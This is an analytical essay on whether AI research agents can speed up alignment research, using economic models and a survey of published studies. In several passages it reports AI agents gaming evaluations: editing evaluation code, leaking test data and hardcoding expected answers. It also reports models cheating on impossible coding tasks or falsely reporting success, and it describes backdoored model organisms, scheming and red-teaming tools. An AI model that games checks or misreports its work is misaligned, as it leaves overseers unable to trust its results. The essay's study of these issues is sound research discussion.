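# Do automated research agents show whether alignment research is limited by labor or by insight?

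## Research labor, insight and the agents that now supply labor

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including where nobody can easily check the result. Researchers call its lines of work agendas, and each has its own question, methods and measures of success. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. AI agents are language models that run code, use tools and work through many steps without a person directing each one, and they now do a growing share of it at a much lower price. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) estimate that one of their agents cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

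Some researchers think alignment research has more good ideas than people to try them, while others think it is short of good ideas. Cheap agents should bring a lot of progress if the first group is right, but a lot of output and little progress if the second is. Agents have already multiplied the hours of work in several research agendas, so we can examine whether useful results rose too and, where they did not, what held them back.

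### Two agendas that differ in almost everything

One research agenda tries to name the concepts inside a language model. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, its activations, and each number is the output of a unit called a neuron. Reading neurons one at a time reveals little about these concepts because each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts, as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained in a 2024 announcement.

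A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to untangle this. It takes the activation, a list of numbers h, and turns it into another list z in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild h from z as b + Dz, where b is a constant and each column of D is one "feature", a direction in the model's internal space. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the usual training objective, which averages this quantity over many activations and makes it as small as possible:

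‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λΩ(z)

The first term penalizes a bad reconstruction. The second penalizes using many features at once, with λ setting how heavily. The network therefore has to reconstruct each activation from a few features, and researchers hope a person could name most of them. In Anthropic's comparison, neurons combine into features and features into the model's internal state, as letters combine into words and words into sentences. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in English, Japanese and Russian text. When researchers artificially increased the feature's activation, the model produced statements that it was the bridge.

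The training objective does not name the features, so somebody has to read the passages that activate each one and write a label. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on that one model. At five minutes a label, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 1,400 years to label 34 million features. This work seems ideal for cheap labor because the task is the same each time and can be divided among any number of workers. But Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis about when the feature will activate, which still needs testing on passages the labeler did not see, and without that testing even 34 million labels could be of very little use.

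The other agenda is about how people could supervise an AI system that is smarter than they are. Developers now train models partly on human judgments of their answers, which stops working once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues study a stand-in for this problem. A small, weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and labels the training data, with some mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. The researchers then measure how far the larger model gets from the weak model's performance, scored as 0, to the performance it would have reached with correct labels, scored as 1.

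Researchers can score any method in the stand-in because they hold the correct answers, which nobody has in the situation it represents. A manager also cannot divide the larger problem into 34 million pieces, because it is unclear how many steps remain or whether present methods are the right kind. Therefore, more hours of work can plainly help with one part of the agenda, but another part may first need a new idea.

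### Labor elasticity

Economists have a measure for how strongly output responds to one input, and it carries over to research. The labor elasticity of an agenda is the percentage change in useful output for a one percent change in research labor, with the other inputs held fixed. For a larger change one uses logarithms:

elasticity = change in ln(useful output) / change in ln(research labor)

Research labor means the hours people or agents spend proposing, running and analyzing research. Useful output means results that hold up and serve the agenda's purpose, a much stricter measure than the number of labels or methods produced.

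Suppose a team doubles its agents, changes nothing else, and gets 10% more useful output. The elasticity is the change in ln(output), ln(1.10) or about 0.095, divided by the change in ln(labor), ln(2) or about 0.693, which gives about 0.14. If the elasticity stayed at that level, a hundredfold increase in agents would not quite double output, and doubling it would take about 150 times the labor. The elasticity would be 1 if doubling the agents doubled output, and 0 if the extra agents added nothing.

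The elasticity is hard to estimate for two reasons. It can change as work proceeds, because the first hundred hours on a problem may produce far more than the tenth hundred. Also, hardly anyone can measure useful output directly, so studies rely on a proxy metric, a score that should move with it. If doubling the agents in the example had raised the score by 50% while useful output rose by the same 10%, the score would give an elasticity of 0.58 instead of 0.14. An agent that works to raise the score is quite likely to create this kind of gap between the score and useful output.

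### What else can hold an agenda back

A low elasticity means that labor is not the main thing in short supply, but it does not show what is. There are at least three other candidates, which should be distinguished because their remedies differ.

A research agenda is labor-limited when more hours of work of the present quality would raise useful output nearly in proportion. Its manager has a list of experiments that everyone agrees are worth running but nobody free to run them, and a new hire can finish some of them within weeks. Wen and colleagues describe their field this way, with "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". Chen and colleagues say much the same about fixing known faults in models, where the time goes into a slow cycle of proposing a method, running it and checking that the fix holds elsewhere.

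When research is limited by insight, new hires do not help much, because they produce variations on methods the team already has and get similar results. The agenda needs a concept or method that more work of the same kind is unlikely to supply. Nineteenth-century physics had this problem with the luminiferous aether, the medium in which light waves supposedly traveled. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, use the aether as an example of a whole field misjudging its evidence, and note that it took the Michelson–Morley experiment and then special relativity to dislodge the idea. The experiment was itself careful labor, so the line between labor and insight is not perfectly sharp. Agent-run research today shows some sign of an insight limit. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of agents that build benchmarks, finds that people still play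 a pivotal role in coming up with the ideas, but the balance may differ in other kinds of research.

Evaluation can also be the scarce input. Reports then pile up faster than senior staff can read them, competent reviewers disagree about whether a result counts, and the team discovers months later that it built on a wrong finding. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, separate crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion for success. They argue that alignment has an unusual number of fuzzy tasks because researchers can't directly observe the outcome that matters. Nobody can safely deploy a powerful model in a dangerous setting to find out whether it misbehaves, so researchers study stand-ins and then have to judge how much the stand-ins show. If those judgments are systematically wrong, producing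 more research doesn't add to what anyone knows.

Research is limited by compute when people have ideas to test and know how they would judge the results, but have to wait for the graphics processors (GPUs) on which models train and run. Anthropic said in 2024, for example, that finding the full set of features in Claude 3 Sonnet with its methods of the time would have taken vastly more computation than training the model had. Adding more labelers would not have reduced the computation needed.

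An agenda can face several of these limits at once, and easing one tends to expose the next. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in their own work to move from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. An agenda may therefore be limited by labor when agents are first used and by evaluation soon afterwards.

### The agents

Feature labelers are the oldest and simplest kind of research agent. In 2023 OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4, then its strongest model, wrote and scored an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. Later labelers do the same for SAE features. People decide in advance what evidence the labeler sees, and the model turns it into a sentence. A labeler therefore supplies a lot of one narrow kind of labor but doesn't choose which experiment to run.

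Interpretability agents choose their own experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one to analyze circuits, the small groups of components that carry out a task inside a model. The agent reads the results so far, writes three to five hypotheses about what a component does, picks the next tests and repeats until it settles on an answer, much like a human specialist. One test swaps a component's output for the output it gives on a different input, which shows whether the model's answer depends on that component. Haklay and colleagues say human expertise is a bottleneck in such work, and checking the explanations by hand creates another.

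Auditing agents investigate a model for hidden or unintended behavior. Researchers test these agents on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. Anthropic researchers made the case for the practice in 2023 in *Model organisms of misalignment*, and Evan Hubinger, in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, likens it to studying a disease in mice. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models with 14 different faults, including flattery and a secret geopolitical loyalty. They planted a fault by training the model either on chats that display it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess. To audit a model, an agent questions it, sometimes using tools that read its activations, and submits guesses about the fault.

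Anthropic has developed agents for several parts of this job. Its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that investigates a single model in depth, one that writes tests for a given behavior, and one that red-teams a model, provoking it in hundreds of parallel conversations to see what goes wrong. Anthropic's red-teaming tool *Petri* (2025) starts from a short scenario written by a person. An auditor model acts out the scenario with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic says that without the judge, people would have to read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, often tens of thousands of tokens (word pieces) each. The scenarios still come largely from people because Anthropic found in October 2025 that models were not especially strong at inventing strategies from scratch. Models have improved a good deal since then.

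Automated alignment researchers (AARs) take on the widest range of work. An AAR receives a problem and a way to score solutions, then proposes methods, writes code, trains models and tries again. Wen and colleagues ran nine AARs at a time on weak-to-strong supervision, each in its own sandbox, and had them share findings in a forum. Chen and colleagues gave each team of five a single fault to reduce, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Both groups had their agents hill-climb, meaning they repeatedly changed a method and kept whatever raised the score.

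### Cheap agents as an experiment on research

Ideally, an economist would measure the labor elasticity of a research field by multiplying its workforce overnight and observing how its output changes. That is impossible with people, who take years to train, but nearly possible with agents. The nine agents of Wen and colleagues worked a total of 800 hours within five days, the equivalent of twenty 40-hour weeks for one person, at a cost of about $18,000. Adding more agents requires only more money, and Wen and colleagues imagine thousands of them compressing months of human research into hours.

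This has serious faults as an experiment. The worst is that other inputs change at the same time. Wen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and Chen and colleagues used the later Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between their results could just as easily come from a better researcher as from more research. Compute also rises, because an AAR that trains models needs a GPU. Wen and colleagues put the cost at $22 per agent-hour, including both compute and the fees for running the agent.

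The effect on a measured elasticity can be large. Suppose that useful output has an elasticity of 0.1 with respect to labor and 0.2 with respect to compute. A laboratory that increases both agents and GPUs tenfold will double its output. If it attributes the whole gain to the agents, it will calculate a labor elasticity of 0.3, three times the true value.

Tooling is harder to quantify. Before the agents of Chen and colleagues propose anything, people have chosen and validated the benchmarks and built the shared leaderboard and scoring software. Some of the results that seem to come from agent-hours therefore come from this human work, which the hourly price leaves out. The agents also add to only some kinds of research labor. In the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, people still set the targets and interpret the results.

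Chen and colleagues also chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, and they say openly that tasks such as supervising a smarter system are different. This is a sensible place to start, but it means someone had already eased the evaluation limit before the agents began. A high elasticity on such a problem would be good evidence about that problem but fairly weak evidence about problems without a benchmark.

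A cleaner test would vary the number of agents while keeping the model, tools and total GPU budget the same, then score the results on something the agents never saw. The further a study departs from this design, the less of any gain we can safely attribute to labor.

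## Models of how research output responds to added labor

The labor elasticity describes how output responds to a small change in labor at one moment. To predict the effect of a tenfold or hundredfold increase in agents, we need the whole curve of output against labor. Economists have several models of this curve, and in nearly all of them it bends as labor grows. The reasons it bends differ between models, and we can often distinguish those reasons by experiment.

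### The idea production function

Growth economics usually starts from a formula based on a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, or a proxy for it such as an algorithm's efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is the labor elasticity of progress at a given A. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 1, a constant number of researchers keeps knowledge growing by the same percentage each year. If φ is below 1, percentage growth slows unless the workforce keeps growing, because ideas get harder to find.

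λ falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make everything twice, as Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out. A second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing.

Published values of λ vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier estimates that range from about 0.1 to 0.85, most of them below 0.5 and several based on patent data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes 0.75, following a well-known study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The choice matters for agents because a hundredfold increase in researchers would speed up progress about 32 times at λ = 0.75 but only 2.5 times at λ = 0.2. Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled many such estimates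 in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, interpret the result as fairly strong diminishing returns.

Erdil and colleagues also estimated λ for the US economy from 1948 to 2014. They got 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, so they could not rule out that adding researchers had no effect. The number of researchers and productivity rose together so smoothly that 67 years of data gave about as much information as three independent observations for distinguishing λ from φ.

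They had more success with Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers measure its strength precisely and often. They estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, which means that doubling the research input would speed up improvement by about 31%. But they measured input by the number of test runs per day on the project's shared testing platform, which reflects compute at least as much as labor. Stockfish also has a score that nearly everyone accepts as the goal, which alignment research mostly lacks.

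These figures apply only loosely to a single alignment agenda. They come from whole economies or fields with good measures of output, and they describe people, whose training and opinions differ. Copies of one model are much more alike. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But agents can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so they may be easier to coordinate than people.

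Trammell mainly objects to keeping the exponent λ constant. With a fixed λ, a large enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast, which is hard to believe because some steps have to wait for others. If each experiment takes six hours, for example, a five-day project has time for at most 20 rounds of learning from results, however many agents it employs. He therefore caps the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, and the cap rises only as tools for dividing and combining the work improve.

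He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time. Comparing teams of different sizes over the same week comes much closer to measuring λ than tracking a single team does. A single team could slow down over the week because the remaining ideas are harder to find, which would reflect φ and provide little evidence about λ.

### Labor and compute

Research also uses compute, which the formula above leaves out. Economists handle two inputs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

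F = [γ K^ρ + (1 − γ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, which replaces labor, L, in the idea production function. K is research compute, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a laboratory can make up for a shortage of labor or compute with more of the other.

If σ is above 1, labor and compute are good substitutes, and F keeps growing without limit as a laboratory adds labor. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows. The labor term disappears and F approaches

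γ^(1/ρ) K

There is no L in this expression. With compute fixed, research effort therefore has a ceiling that no amount of labor can raise.

For example, let σ = 0.5, give both inputs equal weight and start with one unit of each, so that F = 1. With compute fixed, ten times the labor raises F to 1.82 and a hundred times raises it to 1.98, with a ceiling of 2. The elasticity of F with respect to labor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.09 after the tenfold increase. If labor and compute both rise tenfold, F reaches 10.

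The height of the ceiling is very sensitive to σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which also uses equal weights, puts the ceiling at 4 times the starting pace when σ is 0.67 (ρ = −0.5), 32 times when it is 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) and about 1,000 times when it is 0.91 (ρ = −0.1). To forecast the effect of a thousand agents, one would need to know σ much more precisely than economists usually do.

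Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years. A laboratory that can easily substitute one for the other should respond by buying much more compute per researcher. The laboratories did so, which gave σ = 2.58. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models, and those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in near-frontier experiments, they got σ = −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labor contributes nothing without extra experiments.

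The same 27 yearly observations suggest either no ceiling or a very low one, depending on what "compute" means. These data probably can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant. The first estimate is also less reliable than it looks, since it fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently.

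Forethought thinks ρ is between these extremes, from −0.2 to 0. One of its arguments is that algorithms kept improving over the previous decade even though the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments shrank, as training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Researchers can also learn from smaller experiments, stop bad ones early or design better ones. Forethought's range rests mostly on a judgment that a ceiling below about 30 times today's pace is implausible, which a skeptic could reject.

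Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the existing evidence on this inconclusive and suggest two ways to improve it. Laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, which would be expensive with people and cheaper with agents. They could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Even the survey would be useful for alignment, where compute needs probably differ widely between agendas. Labeling a feature takes little compute beyond running the labeler, while an automated alignment researcher (AAR) may have to train a model to test each idea.

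### Many tries at one problem

The models so far treat research as a steady flow. For some problems, it is more natural to model agents as making separate attempts until one works.

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and suppose that attempts are independent. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. Going from 1 attempt to 10 raises the chance nearly tenfold, as in a labor-limited agenda, but after a few hundred, more attempts add little.

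Problems also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agenda has 100 problems, and an agent has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 50 of them and no chance of solving the others, because they need a concept it never proposes. After fifty attempts at each problem, it will almost certainly have solved all or nearly all of the first 50, but even a thousand more attempts at each won't solve any of the rest. The share of problems solved therefore levels off at 50% as attempts increase, and someone who saw only the early part of this curve would conclude that the agenda needed only more labor.

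Often no sharp line separates success from failure, and a laboratory keeps the best of many results. If the quality of results follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 independent results is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 is about 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so each tenfold increase in labor improves the best result by less than the one before.

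Even this is optimistic if the attempts resemble each other. When results correlate at 0.5, half of their variance is common to all of them, and picking the best result can't improve that half. The best of 1,000 such results is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is worse than the best of 100 independent ones. Agents that share their findings may do better than these estimates because later attempts can build on earlier ones, but sharing can also make the attempts more alike.

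A laboratory must also be able to identify its best result. Suppose it ranks results by a score that correlates at 0.5 with their true quality, and that both are normally distributed. The top-scoring result of 1,000 will on average score 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but its true quality will be only 1.6 above, about the same as that of the true best of 10. The gap between score and quality also doubles, from 0.8 standard deviations with 10 attempts to 1.6 with 1,000. In an evaluation-limited agenda, adding agents therefore improves the reported results, but much of the apparent gain is luck.

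Two AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought that AI systems would have little trouble generating ideas and much more trouble separating good ones from bad ones. Errors in judging ideas can also be systematic. *AutoSOTA* (2026), which describes a system that automatically improves published AI methods, warns that an agent free to edit code may change the evaluation, let test data leak into training or write the expected answers into the program. Each of these raises the score without improving the method, and an agent is more likely to happen on one as it makes more attempts.

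### Ideas out of reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give a simple model of an insight limit. Possible improvements hang on a tree like apples. People can reach all of them, slowly, while agents quickly pick the low ones and can't reach the rest. The share of apples left on the tree is

h e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) e^(−r_H x_H)

where h is the share within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples for a given amount spent. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones.

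If only the agents work on the problem, x_H is zero and the second term stays at 1 − h. With h = 0.6, the agents rapidly approach a point where 40% of the improvements remain, and then stop. If people have already found half the improvements of each kind, high and low, the agents add less because there is less for them to find, but they end up further along, with 20% remaining.

Cunningham and Shetty fit this model to what they saw in early 2026, when agents could find improvements to well-studied algorithms that would have taken a skilled person between a week and a month. Running the agent again did not yield another week's worth of improvement. They also note that improvements by AI tended to be shallow. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, two patches credited to AI saved around 1% each, while Muon, a new optimization method that people devised, saved 21%.

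A more capable agent would have a larger h, so the plateau applies only to a particular generation of agents. The model also leaves out the possibility that one human idea opens up a new set of low apples. If that happens often, a good human idea could be worth much more than the formula implies, especially when many agents are available to work out its consequences.

### The work that agents leave to people

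Suppose a team spends ten hours on each result, eight producing it and two checking it. If agents take over all the production, the team still spends two hours checking each result. It can then finish at most five times as many results as before, however many agents it adds.

In general, if agents do a share s of the work and do it k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

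Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With s = 80% and k = 10, the speedup is about 3.6, and as k grows it approaches 5. Raising s to 95% raises the maximum to 20. Once agents are fast, automating more of the job therefore increases the speedup much more than making the agents faster.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same arithmetic for AI development. If the total compute needed is the sum of what two necessary processes use, overall efficiency A follows 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. AI that improves only the second process cannot raise A above A₁, so progress speeds up only temporarily. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead lets the share of tasks that only humans can do shrink as AI improves, which would raise the limit over time.

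The share of work that remains for people is often judgment, and that share may grow. A team that receives five times as many results may have to compare them, resolve contradictions and decide which to build on. If each result takes longer to check as results pile up, the true maximum is below five.

Cunningham and colleagues raise a related concern that AI could become very good at raising scores on AI research benchmarks, where results are easy to check, while improving little at broader work. They mainly ask whether AI is already speeding up its own development enough for the acceleration to sustain itself with no added human labor or compute. They calculate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability, to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

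Cunningham and colleagues assume that, in the long run, research effort and algorithmic efficiency rise by the same factor. Past data suggest that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index. For the process to sustain itself, those 15 points must in turn multiply research effort at least tenfold, or about 15% per point. Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude while the index rose by 16 points, which is about 9% per point, below the 15% needed. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

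They expect the effect to strengthen. Two of them call the calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities. The calculation also concerns more capable AI, rather than more agents of the same kind, and it depends on an index of capability that has no equivalent in alignment research.

### How the limits would show up

When output levels off, agents may have run out of ideas, or they may be waiting for GPUs. One way to check is to seed some of the agents by giving them a promising idea or direction from a person at the start. A good seed should raise the level where output plateaus if the agents were short of ideas, while extra GPUs should help more than a seed if they were short of compute.

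The gap between the score that agents optimize and their score on a held-out test is the best sign of an evaluation limit, but it can miss one. A held-out test exposes methods that fit the quirks of particular data. If both scores measure the wrong thing, a method can do well on both and still be useless, as could happen with a lie-detection benchmark containing only unrealistic lies. A large gap is therefore stronger evidence of an evaluation limit than a small gap is of its absence.

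The table shows what each limit predicts if it is the only one that binds.

| Limit | Useful output as agents are added | Effect of seeding ideas | Gap between proxy and held-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | Rises nearly in proportion, then bends as agents duplicate each other's work | Small: agents start faster but would have found most of the ideas anyway | Small, and grows little with more agents |
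| Insight | Rises quickly, then levels off well short of the goal | Large if the seed is a new kind of idea: the plateau moves up | Small during the rise; may widen later if agents keep chasing tiny gains |
| Evaluation | Levels off or falls while the proxy score keeps rising | Small, unless the idea is a better way to judge results | Widens as agents make more attempts, unless both tests share the same flaw |
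| Compute | Approaches a ceiling that rises when GPUs are added | Moderate if the idea saves experiments, otherwise small | Changes little, because extra agents can run few extra experiments |

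## Arguments over whether alignment research is short of labor or of ideas

Before agents could supply much research labor, alignment researchers were already arguing about what an abundance of it would achieve. Most expected agents to become capable, but they disagreed about whether capable agents would be enough, because they disagreed about what kind of problem alignment is.

### The case for more labor

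Wen and colleagues see more good directions than people to pursue them. They also argue that working on well-specified problems takes researchers' time away from vaguer, riskier projects that need human judgment, so agents that took over the well-specified problems would free people for the others. This could work without deep ideas from the agents, but only if much of the waiting work is well specified and people can make progress on the rest once they have the time.

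Wen and colleagues call a problem outcome-gradable when a score on held-out data shows whether a method worked, without anyone having to judge the reasoning behind it. They acknowledge that most current alignment research is not outcome-gradable. Success on outcome-gradable problems would therefore support the labor view most strongly for the kind of problem where it was already most plausible.

A common objection is that models lack research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has tried them. Wen and colleagues reply that, if results are all that count, research may need only a diversity of ideas. For example, estimating how likely each training label is to be correct sounds elegant but may work less well than training a model on its own predictions. Suppose an expert's favorite idea has a 10% chance of success, while 20 other ideas have a 2% chance each.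 If the 20 are independent, the chance that at least one works is 33%, so a laboratory that can try them all is more likely to succeed than one that tries only the expert's favorite.

But the laboratory must be able to run all 20 attempts. Wen and colleagues chose small models that train in under two hours. If each test took months on a frontier model, an expert's choice of which idea to try would be valuable again. The 20 ideas must also be different, and agents tended to converge on a few methods until people assigned them separate directions, so some of the diversity came from human judgment. More attempts also don't help if agents never propose the necessary idea.

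In 2022, Jan Leike, one of Wen's co-authors, described the more ambitious goal of building AI that does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He called it a minimum viable product for alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that this should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. People who could align a superintelligence unaided could build the automated researcher first and get its help, and it might still succeed if they couldn't do it themselves. Carlsmith also worries that safety work that depends on slow, scarce people will fall behind if AI accelerates the rest of AI development.

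The timing of AI development could disrupt this plan. A commenter on Leike's essay, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, asks whether, before the automated researcher has done much work, developers will build systems that need conceptual progress to make them safe.

### The case for missing ideas

*Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* argues against having AI do much of the work of aligning superintelligence. According to the essay, this plan treats alignment like shoveling sand, a huge job that enough workers can finish, but no amount of human-level AI labor will help if there is bedrock underneath. Its reason for suspecting bedrock is that we are very far from knowing how we would recognize a solution.

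Taken literally, this is a very strong claim. The best human experts supply insight as well as hours, so if no amount of labor at their level could help, people could not solve the problem either. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) makes a narrower argument that seems more plausible, which is that the main bottleneck is the ignorance of whoever gives the AI the job. He illustrates this with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink, which even a more skilled expert couldn't draw.

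A client who doesn't understand the problem doesn't know what to ask for and can't tell an expert from a confident impostor. For the same reason, people who train a model on their own judgments can't reliably reward expert thinking about alignment. Worst of all, the client may not notice that anything went wrong, and so won't try to fix it.

Wentworth imagines somebody asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model produces the kind of text that would follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internals and finds no sign of deception, so their boss concludes that the answer is trustworthy. There was no deception, but the answer had nothing to do with whether the plan was good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

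He thinks even partial understanding helps, so he advises people who hope to hand alignment to AI to learn more about alignment themselves. If he is right, how much research output rises with more agents depends on the people directing them. The same hundred agents should produce more useful output when directed by someone who knows the subject well, and an experiment could test this.

In 2025 Wentworth returned to the subject in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, a critique of work on using AI safely even if it is scheming against its developers. He thinks disaster is more likely to come from "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem, than from scheming. A commenter on the post defends this view and predicts that the same AI systems will make verifiable breakthroughs in other fields and produce slop in alignment. One reason is that skill on problems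 with checkable answers may not carry over to problems without them. Another is that training rewards whatever evaluators like, so it favors answers that play to any predictable biases they have.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled the chapter on AI companies' alignment work in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "An Alchemy, Not a Science". Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from superintelligence. The comparison fits the view that alignment research is short of insight well. Alchemists worked for centuries without the modern idea of a chemical element, and more furnaces would not have given them that idea. But chemists inherited substances and techniques from them, so the labor was not all wasted.

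New concepts may also have to be developed in sequence, each building on what people learned by using the previous one. Agents might still finish the sequence sooner by thinking faster than people, but speed helps less if each step needs long experiments or researchers who were never attached to the old concepts.

The most direct reply to Wentworth is that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. In a review published with Wentworth's 2023 essay, the reviewer points out that if this were mostly false, someone who had fully solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer thinks a cautious developer, moving one step at a time, could get some value from automated researchers. But the reviewer doesn't think training an AI to explain its work clearly settles the matter, because people who can't judge alignment research also can't test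 whether the training carried over to that research.

Carlsmith agrees that building superintelligence safely will probably take a deep understanding that nobody has yet, but he doubts that this understanding must come from research nobody can test. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. He also asks how much untestable conceptual work went into rockets or nuclear reactors. This is a good answer to the claim that a missing formulation makes evaluation hopeless, but it doesn't show that agents will find the formulation. Rockets are also a slightly favorable example, since engineers could learn from many failed ones.

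### The case that evaluation is the limit

Bowkis and colleagues worry about a research program that appears to succeed when it hasn't. They set aside sabotage by agents and the possibility that the search for a solution fails. The program they describe ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation of agents is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal).

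Some of the fuzzy tasks behind this assessment are also hard to supervise, because human judgment on them is systematically flawed. Recognizing a bus in a picture is a fuzzy task too, since the criteria are hard to write down, but people do it reliably and can teach a model to do it. They are much less reliable at judging how far the results of an experiment on a weak model apply to a stronger one, and a model that learns this from their feedback will also learn their mistakes.

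Combining results is another such task. Suppose we start from even odds that the next model is safe or scheming, and each of ten papers reports a finding that is twice as likely if the model is safe. The probability of scheming falls to about 0.1% if the findings are independent, but only to 33% if all ten depend on one shared assumption and together provide no more evidence than a single paper. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all assume the same theory of how agents behave. Every paper could be correct within its stated uncertainty, and the combined assessment could still be badly overconfident.

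They expect errors by agents to be harder to find than errors by people. Training agents for human approval leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. In future, people may be unable to understand some of the agents' arguments.

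Bowkis and colleagues cite early evidence from developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The testers caught this behavior, so the results show that models will fake success but give little indication of how often faked success gets past a careful reviewer.

The argument also needs a reason why later research won't correct the errors the way it has in physics. Bowkis and colleagues answer that an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. This is convincing for the final decision to deploy a very powerful system, but less so for most of the earlier research, where another team can repeat an experiment and find the error without any harm.

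Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it, which helps show where evaluation should be the bottleneck. In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a score, such as how often a model flatters its user, has improved. In what he calls normal science, which includes much work with model organisms, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether an explanation predicts new results. In conceptual research, experiments and proofs can't settle the questions in time, so people can only think and argue. He includes threat models, overall safety strategies and attempts to define agency in this last category, and notes that people have a poor record of reaching agreement on such questions.

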